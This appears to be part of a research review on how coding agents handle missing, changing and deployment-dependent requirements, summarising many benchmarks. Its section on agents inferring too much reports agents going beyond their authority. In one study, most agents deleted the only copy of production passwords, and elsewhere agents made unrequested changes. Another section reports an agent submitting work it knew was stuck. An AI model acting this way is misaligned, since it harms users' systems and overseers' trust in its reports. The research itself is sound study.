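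In the 72 runs that make up the first five groups, the agent mishandled evidence that the project could provide. Only five of those runs failed mainly because the agent never ran the decisive experiment. In the two largest groups, agents saw the evidence but overrode it, so giving them more files to read would probably not have been enough.

The 24 runs in which the agent got stuck are a different problem. Small Qwen and Gemma models accounted for 14 of them, and most of these models did badly even with the full request. Among the leading models, the agent got stuck in about 12% of the audited failures.

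*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found, through manual inspection of runs, that agents tended to start work before reading the parts of a project that their changes depended on. To a user, this may look the same as an agent reading a rule and ignoring it, but an instruction to read more files helps only when the agent hasn't read the rule.

### How far these results apply

Neither benchmark measures how often agents miss requirements in everyday work. TiGanEval's designers removed most of the requirements from each opening request, but 44 of the 100 real requests they examined were complete. SWE-RPG uses the original requests, but Zhou and colleagues selected its 163 tasks from more than 2,000 candidates, partly because they could verify a reference list of missing requirements for each. The results are better evidence of what agents do when requirements are missing than of how often requests leave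 them out.

Models also played a large part in building both benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 drafted TiGanEval's tasks by removing statements of the rules from each project and leaving clues behind. People then revised the tasks and checked that the clues pointed to a single correct behaviour. Clues in a real project may not do so, because its records may be incomplete, out of date or contradictory. That would make the rules harder to infer, although a developer might also have stated them plainly in a comment.

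The simulated user seems fairly reliable. Liu and colleagues had it rewrite 30 messages five times each, and 96% of the 150 new versions conveyed what the user had observed without adding anything. Repeating the whole evaluation three times for two models changed the average scores by a few points, far less than the difference between the partial and full conditions. The main TiGanEval result is therefore unlikely to be noise.

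SWE-RPG depends more on models' judgment, because GPT-5.4 drafted the lists of implicit requirements and GPT-5.6 Sol decided which runs had failed to understand them. The accepted change also influenced those lists, but its developer may have chosen one of several reasonable behaviours, so an agent that chose another hasn't necessarily misunderstood the request.

One task in TestJack, Yao and colleagues' audit of passing patches, asked for a command-line option that writes output to a named file, with a colon between the output format and the file name. The reference solution also handles file names that contain a colon, but many of the agents' patches don't. The request didn't make this requirement clear, so Yao and colleagues classified the problem as a defect in the request and did not reject the patches for it. Under a stricter rule, the same patches would count as failures to infer a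 requirement.

### When an agent infers too much

An agent that looks for unstated requirements may also do things the user doesn't want. TiGanEval checks only the five requirements of each task, so an unnecessary change doesn't lower the agent's score unless it violates one of them. In practice, such changes take time to review and can cause damage.

Tang and colleagues found that the agent had gone beyond the scope of the request in 10% of the episodes in which developers objected. In one session, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent wrote a full migration. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* measured this problem in controlled coding tasks. The highest rates it observed were 59.33% of cases for unintended changes inside existing code and 10.33% for unrequested files. Many of these changes may have been harmless.

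Qu, Zhang and colleagues studied actions with more serious consequences in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026). In one of their 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two useless files, some project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the two useless files and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in the example deleted the passwords.

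The scenarios came in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. In the paired test, Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs without that paragraph and in none with it. The missing information was a limit, as in the OpenRefine task.

The differences between products were even larger. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. A model's guesses therefore do much less harm when the product requires permission before the agent acts on them.

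## Do assistants ask when they should, and how much do the answers help?

Clarification means asking the user for missing information. It lets an agent avoid guessing, but each question takes some of the user's time.

### When a question is worth asking

Let *q* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *L*. If the user can give the right answer, the agent should ask when:

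(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of guessing right, a wrong guess would waste four hours, and a question takes ten minutes of the user's time. Guessing would waste 0.2 × 240 = 48 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. It should guess only if *q*, its chance of guessing right, is above 1 − 10/240, or about 96%.

The rule fails if the agent overestimates *q*, and models are usually overconfident about their own work. An agent that puts *q* at 97% instead of 80% expects to lose only 7.2 minutes by guessing, so it guesses. If it doesn't notice that the request leaves a choice open, it acts as if *q* were 100% and won't ask, however large *L* is.

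The user may also be away or not know the answer. If the chance of a useful answer is *a*, the agent should ask when *a* × (1 − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. In this example, asking is not worthwhile if *a* is below about 21%. A wrong answer can be worse than none, because it gives the agent a reason to stop looking. In the payment retry, the user was mistaken, so checking the payment records would have been safer than relying on the answer.

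### SWE-Clar: questions first, then software

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much answers help on 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent acts as the freelancer and starts with an incomplete request and some project files:

1. The agent reads the files and questions a simulated client, which knows the complete requirements. There is no limit on the number of questions, but the agent can't start building yet.
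2. A supervisor model checks each reply before the agent sees it. It sends back replies that are wrong or that reveal much more than the agent asked for.
3. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the researchers use the record of the conversation to start two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.
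4. In the other run, the agent answers questions about what the software should do. There are 512 of these across the 100 tasks, one for each requirement, and a partly correct answer earns half a point.

The two runs are separate because the questions in the second could reveal requirements the agent had missed. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as client, supervisor and grader throughout. Agents had instructions to ask about missing details, so the results show how well they ask and use the answers, not whether they would ask without being told to.

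| Model | Working software | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks, each figure for working software has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Two of the cheaper models also did every task without a client, and again with the complete requirements:

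| | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks completed | Luna: requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks completed | Flash: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| After asking | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Asking questions closed 62% of Luna's gap between working without questions and working from complete requirements, and about half of Flash's.

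### Why the answers don't close the gap

Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions and 25 when it had the complete requirements, so roughly half of the 51 failures came from missing information. The rest were mistakes that better questions would not have prevented. The split for Flash was similar.

The information was missing mainly because the agents stopped asking too early. In a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the agent ended it. This was partly because the client was instructed to respond to a request for all the requirements by asking which part the agent wanted to discuss first, so the agent had to think of each topic itself. A real client might volunteer more.

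Agents also misunderstood some of what they learned. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agent's later answer about it was wrong in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and incomplete in another 2.4% to 14.9%.

For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent explained the behaviour correctly but wrote software that failed the tests. In one task, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error for malformed historical data and return empty results for an empty history. But its code first converted the input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list, so the program never reported the error. Each task has about five requirements, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the task.

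Even a simulated client with the complete requirements makes mistakes. The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. About 300 of those, or 7% of all replies, were wrong in the first draft, and most were right after revision. Real clients have no supervisor, and they may be unavailable or undecided about what they want, so agents would probably gain less from asking them.

### Do agents notice that they should ask?

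*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study that much of this research builds on. It used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. A simulated user had the original description and could answer questions from it. The agents saw a mixture of shortened and complete descriptions, so a good agent would ask questions only about the shortened ones.

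Without encouragement, the models almost never asked. When the instructions allowed questions if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened tasks and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. Telling it that questions were critical to success reduced these figures to 18% and 3%. Given the same instruction, Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama 3.1 70B asked on 94% of the shortened tasks and 93% of the complete ones, which suggests that it couldn't tell them apart.

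In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete descriptions, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% of its own. They acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes three unclear versions of each of 750 short programming problems, made by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems when they were clear and 8.9% when it had to guess. It did worst on the versions with vague terms, solving 6.7%. This is an extreme case, because a short exercise has no surrounding project where the model could look for the missing information.

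The benchmark then tested eleven agents in conversation with a scripted user. All eleven had instructions that encouraged questions. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing technical conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 93.0% and CodeLlama-70B only 38.5%. The agents were weaker at asking what the user wanted to achieve. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, covering 75.4% of the key points.

In a larger project, an agent may not discover a gap until it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 150 coding tasks and 150 database queries. Each has three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or two conflicting instructions. The answers aren't in the project, and the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. The agent can ask a simulated human, which gives the missing information if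 the question concerns a gap and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

These are the results for the coding tasks, where success means that at least one of three attempts passed:

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
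| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The best result on the database queries was Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3%, compared with 90.7% when it had full information.

As in TiGanEval, a single miss fails the whole task, so the success rates make the agents look worse than they are. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but all four models still missed more than 60% of the gaps on the coding tasks.

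Agents sometimes notice a problem and still don't ask. One category of failure in Trinh and colleagues' analysis was not following the user's intent. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in that category, the model had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often proceeded on a wrong belief without noticing a problem.

### Getting agents to ask

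Commercial coding agents have tools for asking questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to HiL-Bench, found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity rarely used theirs. Some of these products strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code.

Stronger instructions helped some products much more than others. When the researchers added an extra question tool and told agents that they would fail if they didn't ask, Codex with GPT-5.5 raised its success rate from 7% to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best set of changes for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

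Such a rule suits HiL-Bench, where the project never contains the answer, but would be harmful in TiGanEval, where the agent can find every requirement in the project. Most real projects contain some of the answers but not all, so an instruction tuned on either benchmark could make an agent perform worse on them.

Another approach is to have one agent edit the code while a second watches its progress for signs of missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified tasks with shortened descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the research for Codex users, the model solved 54.8% without asking and 70.4% with the full descriptions, so the pair recovered almost all of the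 loss.

The pair also seems to have skipped questions when they weren't needed. It asked none on 31.2% of the tasks and solved 76.9% of those, about the same as the 77.6% that the model solved when it couldn't ask.

Asking closed the gap here but not in SWE-Clar, probably because the tasks are different. An agent given a shortened bug report still has a working project in which it can reproduce the fault, and the model solved more than half the tasks without any answers. The SWE-Clar agents had to build new software that followed a particular client's rules, and the two models tested without a client completed only 5% and 6% of the tasks.

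Other methods also separate finding gaps from writing code. *CONTRA* (2026) generates many possible questions, then removes the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it chose better ones than the *Ask or Assume?* method on a set of programming problems, with all four models tested. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent score how much the request leaves open, separately from its confidence in its next action. The agent must ask if the first score reaches a set threshold. This is close to the rule for asking, but it depends on the agent's own estimate and doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong guess.

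Training may help more than instructions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to ask better questions. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database queries or coding tasks also improved its questions on the other.

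### How many questions are too many?

An agent that asks about everything soon wastes more time than it saves. Fifty questions at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, twice the time lost to the wrong guess in the first example. HiL-Bench therefore scores agents by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps they resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant. This score is low if either share is low. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of whose questions are relevant, scores 14.5%.

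Irrelevant questions make it take longer to get a useful answer. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked nearly four questions for every relevant one. At ten minutes per question, getting one useful answer would take about 38 minutes. That is still less than the 48 minutes that guessing would waste on average, but a user might well stop answering before then. Trinh and colleagues argue that asking too much is as bad as asking too little, though they didn't study how real users react.

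More questions don't necessarily produce better software. In *Ask or Assume?*, Kimi K2.6 asked an average of 8.71 questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 3.06, but both solved 69.4% of the tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from an average of 4.03 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.02, because it looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 asked detailed questions about the implementation that users often couldn't answer.

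Combining questions also saves the user time. In ClarEval, GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message and needed an average of 1.49 exchanges to settle a missing condition. Qwen2.5-Coder asked one question, waited for the reply, then asked another, and needed an average of 2.40 exchanges.

Needless questions are hard to remove without losing useful ones. In a study of engineering design, *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), letting an agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but the agent also asked 45 questions on tasks whose descriptions were already complete. The researchers then allowed questions only about points that the agent itself had marked as assumptions. This eliminated the needless questions but also lost three correct results, because the agent didn't ask about assumptions it had marked.

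### When should the agent ask?

An answer is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. If 60% of the work depends on it, the answer can be worth at most 40% of its value at the start. The researchers expected late answers about goals to lose more of their value than late answers about data sources, because a missing goal usually affects nearly every step, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

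They tested this on 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of requests with details deliberately removed. The agents couldn't ask. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the agent normally needed with a complete request. These are the success rates for missing goals and missing inputs, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked:

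| When the information arrived | Tool use: goal | Tool use: input | Coding: goal | Coding: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, short jobs using outside services, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% of the steps no longer helped. In the coding tasks, even information that arrived after 90% of the steps was much better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo actions in other systems. The coding results therefore don't support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent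 worse off than no answer. These results come from only 18 tasks and three models, and are noisy enough that an answer after 10% of the steps sometimes appeared to help more than having it from the start.

On their own, agents asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

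SWE-Clar provides stronger evidence for asking before writing code. Li and colleagues repeated all 100 tasks, this time letting the agent switch freely between asking questions and coding. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also understood the requirements less well at the end. The researchers suggest that the agents may have confused old assumptions with newer answers, but they didn't test this.

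The best order seems to be to explore the project, ask questions, and then write code. The SWE-Clar agents could read the project files before and between questions. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks, without access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

Some questions will still come up later. In the real Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, on average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, when an agent that could ask only at the start might already have begun building.

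## What happens when requirements change during the work?

Even a complete request can become wrong during the work, because the user has second thoughts or the business changes its rules.

A changed requirement differs from a missing one because the project already contains a decision that is now wrong. That decision may be in the code, the tests that check for it and the agent's conversation history, alongside many other decisions that still hold. The agent has to remove every trace of the old decision without changing the others.

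### A test for the old rule

Suppose the shop that takes 10% off orders over $40 raises the threshold to $100. The project still has this test:

```python
def test_two_items():
    assert cart_total([30, 30]) == 54
```

Correct code now returns $60, so the test fails. An agent that treats every existing test as a requirement may undo the change, while one that freely rewrites failing tests may later hide a real error. The test output looks the same whether the test is outdated or the code is wrong, so the agent has to work out whether the new request replaced the rule behind the test.

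An agent can also accidentally leave the old rule in place. It might make the threshold an option, `cart_total(prices, threshold=40)`, and pass 100 from the checkout page. The old test still passes, and any other page that calls the function without the option still uses the old threshold.

### An instruction from early in the session

At the start of a session, a user says the shop must never send marketing emails to customers who checked out as guests. Hours later, the user asks for a reminder email about abandoned carts, and the agent sends it to everyone with an email address.

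Like Ark, Claude Code shortens long histories. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Milestone* that it drops the output of old tool calls and replaces long stretches of the session with a summary. They observed that the agent read and searched the project much more just after a summary, apparently to rebuild its understanding. Searching can recover facts about the code, but not a rule that the user stated only in conversation.

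### A new feature that breaks an old one

The shop starts accepting gift cards. The agent implements a $25 card as an item with a price of −25, which is simple and works for most orders. A customer with two $30 items and a gift card should pay $29, the discounted total of $54 minus $25. But the prices add up to $35, which is below the original $40 threshold, so the customer loses the discount and pays $35. The discount tests contain no gift cards, and the gift card tests use small orders, so all the tests pass.

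*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 320 successive requests for 32 web applications. After each follow-up request, an automated browser user checked the new feature, one earlier feature, and usually the new feature combined with an earlier one. The combinations consistently scored lowest, even though the models included recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, which had the best overall scores.

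### EvoCode-Bench: adding, correcting and replacing

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 projects. In each, a user makes 5 to 15 successive requests, for a total of 227 across the projects. Each request adds to, corrects or replaces earlier behaviour, and some do more than one of these. In one project, the agent builds a tool for processing data files. In the fifth request, the user asks it to store checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) in a new format, under the field name `blake2b`. In the tenth, the user replaces that field with two, `checksum` and `algorithm`. An agent that adds the new fields but keeps writing the old one fails.

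After each request, hidden tests check everything the user still wants. The researchers remove checks for behaviour that a later request has replaced, so the benchmark measures old behaviour left in the code, not whether an outdated test misleads the agent.

The design's main strength is that each model attempts the same requests under two conditions. In one, it works on its own code from the earlier rounds and stops at the first failure. The score counts a round as passed if any of four runs got that far. In the other, the researchers supply correct code for all the earlier rounds, and the model has one attempt at the next request. These are the results for the top five of the 13 models:

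| Model | Rounds passed, own code | Rounds passed, correct code supplied | Whole projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

When the models worked from their own code, the average pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 15.8% in round 8. The later requests were not much harder in themselves, because the average pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8 when the models were given correct code.

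Shen and colleagues attribute much of this fall to problems that build up in the agent's code. But stopping at the first failure would produce a decline even without them. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing each round, regardless of its earlier code's quality, only 33% of its runs would get through five rounds.

The same rule also undermines the paper's finding that models could solve 57.0% of 21,234 failed rounds when given correct starting code. Each run ended at its first failure, and only 3,342 runs failed, so the agent never reached most of those "failed" rounds.

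A language model labelled the cause of each failed round, and the researchers checked every label. In most failures, the agent had not met a requirement. Regressions, in which an edit broke something that used to work, caused 2.4% of failures when the user asked for an addition and 11.2% when the user asked for a correction to earlier behaviour. When the user asked to replace earlier behaviour, 14.9% of failures came from the agent leaving the old behaviour in place, though that figure seems to rest on only about 47 failures.

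Writing requirements down in the project may help. In four projects, the user's requirements were in a specification file that changed between rounds. Models passed an average of 50.1% of rounds in those projects, compared with about 21% in the others. Four projects are too few to rule out that the tasks in them were easier.

### SWE-Milestone: errors that accumulate

Deng and colleagues avoid the problem of stopping at the first failure. Their benchmark follows seven open-source projects through 98 milestones, each a group of related changes from the project's real history, with a written specification that averages 1,348 words. In the continuous condition, the agent builds each milestone on its own earlier code and carries on even if some of its work is wrong. In the independent condition, it starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point. *Agentic Software* (2026) appears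 to describe the same benchmark under an earlier name, EvoClaw.

The score combines two measures:

recall = tests fixed ÷ tests that the milestone should fix

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The average milestone should make 17 failing tests pass. An agent that fixes 15 of them and breaks 15 other tests has a recall of 88% and a precision of 52%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 65%. The average milestone also has 6,218 existing tests, so breaking a tiny share of them is enough to lower the score a lot.

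Deng and colleagues report scores above 80% in the independent condition, but the best score in the continuous condition was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% in the independent condition to 21.1% in the continuous one. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones in the continuous condition, and most of those completed came early.

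The agents could still write new features. Recall grew at a nearly steady rate over a run, while precision levelled off as regressions accumulated. In the runs by Claude Opus 4.6, old errors spread to later milestones, and some stopped later tests from running. In the middle of a run, agents that continued on the same code needed about 17% fewer steps than in the independent condition, because they already knew the project. They lost this advantage later, when they had more errors to repair.

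Scores also varied with how agents worked. Agents that edited the same files repeatedly and seldom ran tests scored lowest. Moderate testing was associated with the best scores, and very frequent testing didn't guarantee a good one. These are only correlations, since an agent may edit more because its code is already broken.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba and Sun Yat-sen University, found regressions over even longer stretches of history. Its 100 tasks cover an average of 233 days of real development, and agents have up to 20 rounds to reach the later version of the code. Most of the 20 models avoided breaking any passing tests in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. The target version stays the same throughout each task, so these regressions happened without any reversal of the requirements.

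### SWE-Interact: one message or many

Requirements can also arrive gradually without contradicting each other. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 tasks from existing benchmarks in two forms. In one, the agent received the complete description. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code, and added or corrected details over several messages. Both forms used the same final tests.

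The researchers modelled this user on the "expert nitpicker" common in SWE-chat. They also tried a neutral user, who hands over the requirements when the agent asks for them. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Model | Complete description | Neutral user | Nitpicking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
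| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

The nitpicking user roughly halved the success rates of the two best models. Most of that loss already appeared with the neutral user, who needed about half as many exchanges. The further drop of 4 to 7 points could be due to chance, since there were only 75 tasks. Much of the difference must therefore come from something other than the number of stages, perhaps from details getting lost when a simulated user passes them on.

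Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs. About a third of the labels were for requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented, like the rule about guest customers. Another third were for ordinary programming mistakes. About 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a flaw in the benchmark rather than the agent.

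### Constraint Decay: more rules from the start

Projects also collect rules about how to build things, such as which database to use, how to divide the code into folders, and which library to use for a given job. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured how such rules affect backend code, the part of an application that runs on a server.

Every agent had to build the same service, a blogging site's backend with 19 operations, in one of eight web frameworks. The researchers then added up to three rules: a fixed four-layer structure for the code, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. The same 291 checks applied to every version. Averaging the published scores of the eight combinations of agent and model that did reasonably well without extra rules gives these results:

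| Extra rules | Checks passed | Runs with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 51% |
| One | 67% | 35% |
| Two | 53% | 18% |
| Three | 49% | 17% |

Each version of the task adds rules to the previous one, but every agent starts with an empty project and receives all its rules in a single prompt. The experiment therefore measures how hard it is to meet many rules at once, not how hard it is to adapt to new ones.

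The number of rules does not explain the whole loss either. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered the share of checks passed by 19 points on average, and requiring the simpler SQLite lowered it by 14. The rule about code structure lowered it by 9 points, while the rule about the access library made no clear difference. GPT-5.2 did better with all three rules (48.0%) than with two (27.1%). Much of the decline may come from the extra work of using a database correctly. Faulty queries and other database errors were the leading cause of wrong behaviour in the two models whose failures Dente and colleagues analysed.

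Real malfunctions caused most of the loss. A run that broke a rule scored zero, but removing this penalty would only reduce the average drop from 30 points to 28. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may handle databases better.

### Is the cause change, or just a long task?

Long tasks are hard even when the requirements don't change. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave agents all the required changes for a new software release at once. Each task affected 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of the much smaller tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A low score on a long project is therefore not evidence that changing requirements caused it.

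SWE-Milestone avoids this problem by using the same milestones in both conditions, so their size can't explain the difference. The conditions differ in whether the agent inherits its own earlier code and a longer session. This is good evidence that an agent's past errors make later work harder, but the comparison doesn't separate milestones that add behaviour from those that replace it.

Only EvoCode-Bench labels requests in this way. In the first three rounds, models working on their own code passed 43.2% of rounds with additions, 31.9% of those with corrections and 25.0% of those with replacements. The higher rate for additions partly reflects round 1, which is the easiest to pass and can only contain additions. Rounds 2 and 3 had an average pass rate of 31.7% across all types, close to the rate for corrections. In rounds 4 to 6, which don't have this imbalance, the rates were nearly equal,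 at 23.9% for additions, 24.3% for corrections and 24.5% for replacements.

The pass rates therefore provide little evidence that changed requirements are harder than added ones, although the two lead to different mistakes. A direct test would compare two versions of each project with the same final requirements and number of rounds. The user would reverse earlier decisions in one version and only add to them in the other.

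## Why do unusual deployment setups defeat changes that worked in development?

An agent can understand every requirement and produce a change that passes thorough tests but still fails in production, because the tests ran on a different machine under different conditions.

Suppose an agent makes the payment retry safe by creating an idempotency key for each order and keeping it in the program's memory, so that a retry can reuse it. This works in development, where one copy of the program runs, but in production three copies share the traffic. If a customer presses "Pay" again after a timeout, the request may reach a copy that doesn't have the key. That copy would create a new key, and the payment service would charge the card twice. Storing the key in the shop's database would prevent this.

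### What differs in production

The number of copies is one of seven common differences. Each can break an assumption that was true during development:

| Difference | Assumption that held in development | What happens in production |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The machine has the right system libraries | A ready-made component needs a newer library than the server has |
| Settings | The database password is in a setting called `DB_PASSWORD` | The company uses another name, so the program finds no password |
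| Permissions | The program can write to its own folder | It runs under a restricted account and can't save uploaded files |
| Network | The database is on the same machine | The database is on another machine, and a firewall blocks the connection |
| Data volume | A search takes a few milliseconds | The table has 50 million rows instead of 100, and the search times out |
| Several copies | One copy sends the nightly email | Each of three copies sends it |
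| Start-up order | The database is already running | The program starts first and can't connect |

The example about versions comes from *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026), which studied how well agents set up the software a project needs. Projects spread information about that software across user instructions, package lists, build scripts and the code itself, and these sources may be incomplete or contradict each other. For example, a project may list every Python package it uses but leave out a system library that one of them depends on.

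A wrong environment can also make test results look better than they are. Cheng and colleagues point out that a missing optional package may cause a test suite toskip some tests silently. An agent that only looks for failures would then find none, even though the relevant tests never ran.

Cheng and colleagues asked agents to set up 54 scientific and open-source projects. Codex and Claude Code produced an average of 23.5 environments that ran. A system designed for this job produced 43.5 with the same language models, but used 2 to 10 times as many tokens. The models could therefore do much more of this work when the program around them organised it better. The experiment tested building an environment from scratch, which may be harder than fitting a change into an existing one.

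### Containers, Kubernetes and health checks

Developers reduce these differences with containers. A container packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs, so the program runs in nearly the same environment on any compatible machine. With Docker, a popular container tool, the developer writes instructions in a file often called a Dockerfile. Docker follows them to build an image, a saved template from which it can start any number of containers. For a program with several parts, Docker Compose can start a container for each part and connect them.

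Containers solve many version problems, but settings, passwords, data and network connections usually still come from outside the image. An image built for one type of processor may also fail on another.

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines. It starts the number of copies of a program set in its configuration, replaces any that fail and distributes requests among the working copies. Its basic unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers.

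To decide which copies are working, Kubernetes regularly runs health checks called probes. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds:

- A **startup probe** checks whether the program has started. Kubernetes holds back the other probes until it succeeds.
- A **readiness probe** checks whether the program can handle requests. If it fails, Kubernetes stops sending traffic to that pod but leaves it running.
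- A **liveness probe** checks whether the program is still working. If it fails repeatedly, Kubernetes restarts the container.

Kubernetes only gets the result of each probe, so a badly written probe can cause a failure even when the rest of the program is correct.

### A health check that reports "ready" too early

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a readiness check to the shop's checkout service. The agent writes this:

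```python
@app.get("/ready")
def ready():
    return "ready", 200
```

Kubernetes takes a 200 response from `/ready` to mean that the service can accept requests. On the development machine, the database has been running all day, so the service is ready as soon as it starts. A test that checks whether `/ready` returns 200 passes and covers every line.
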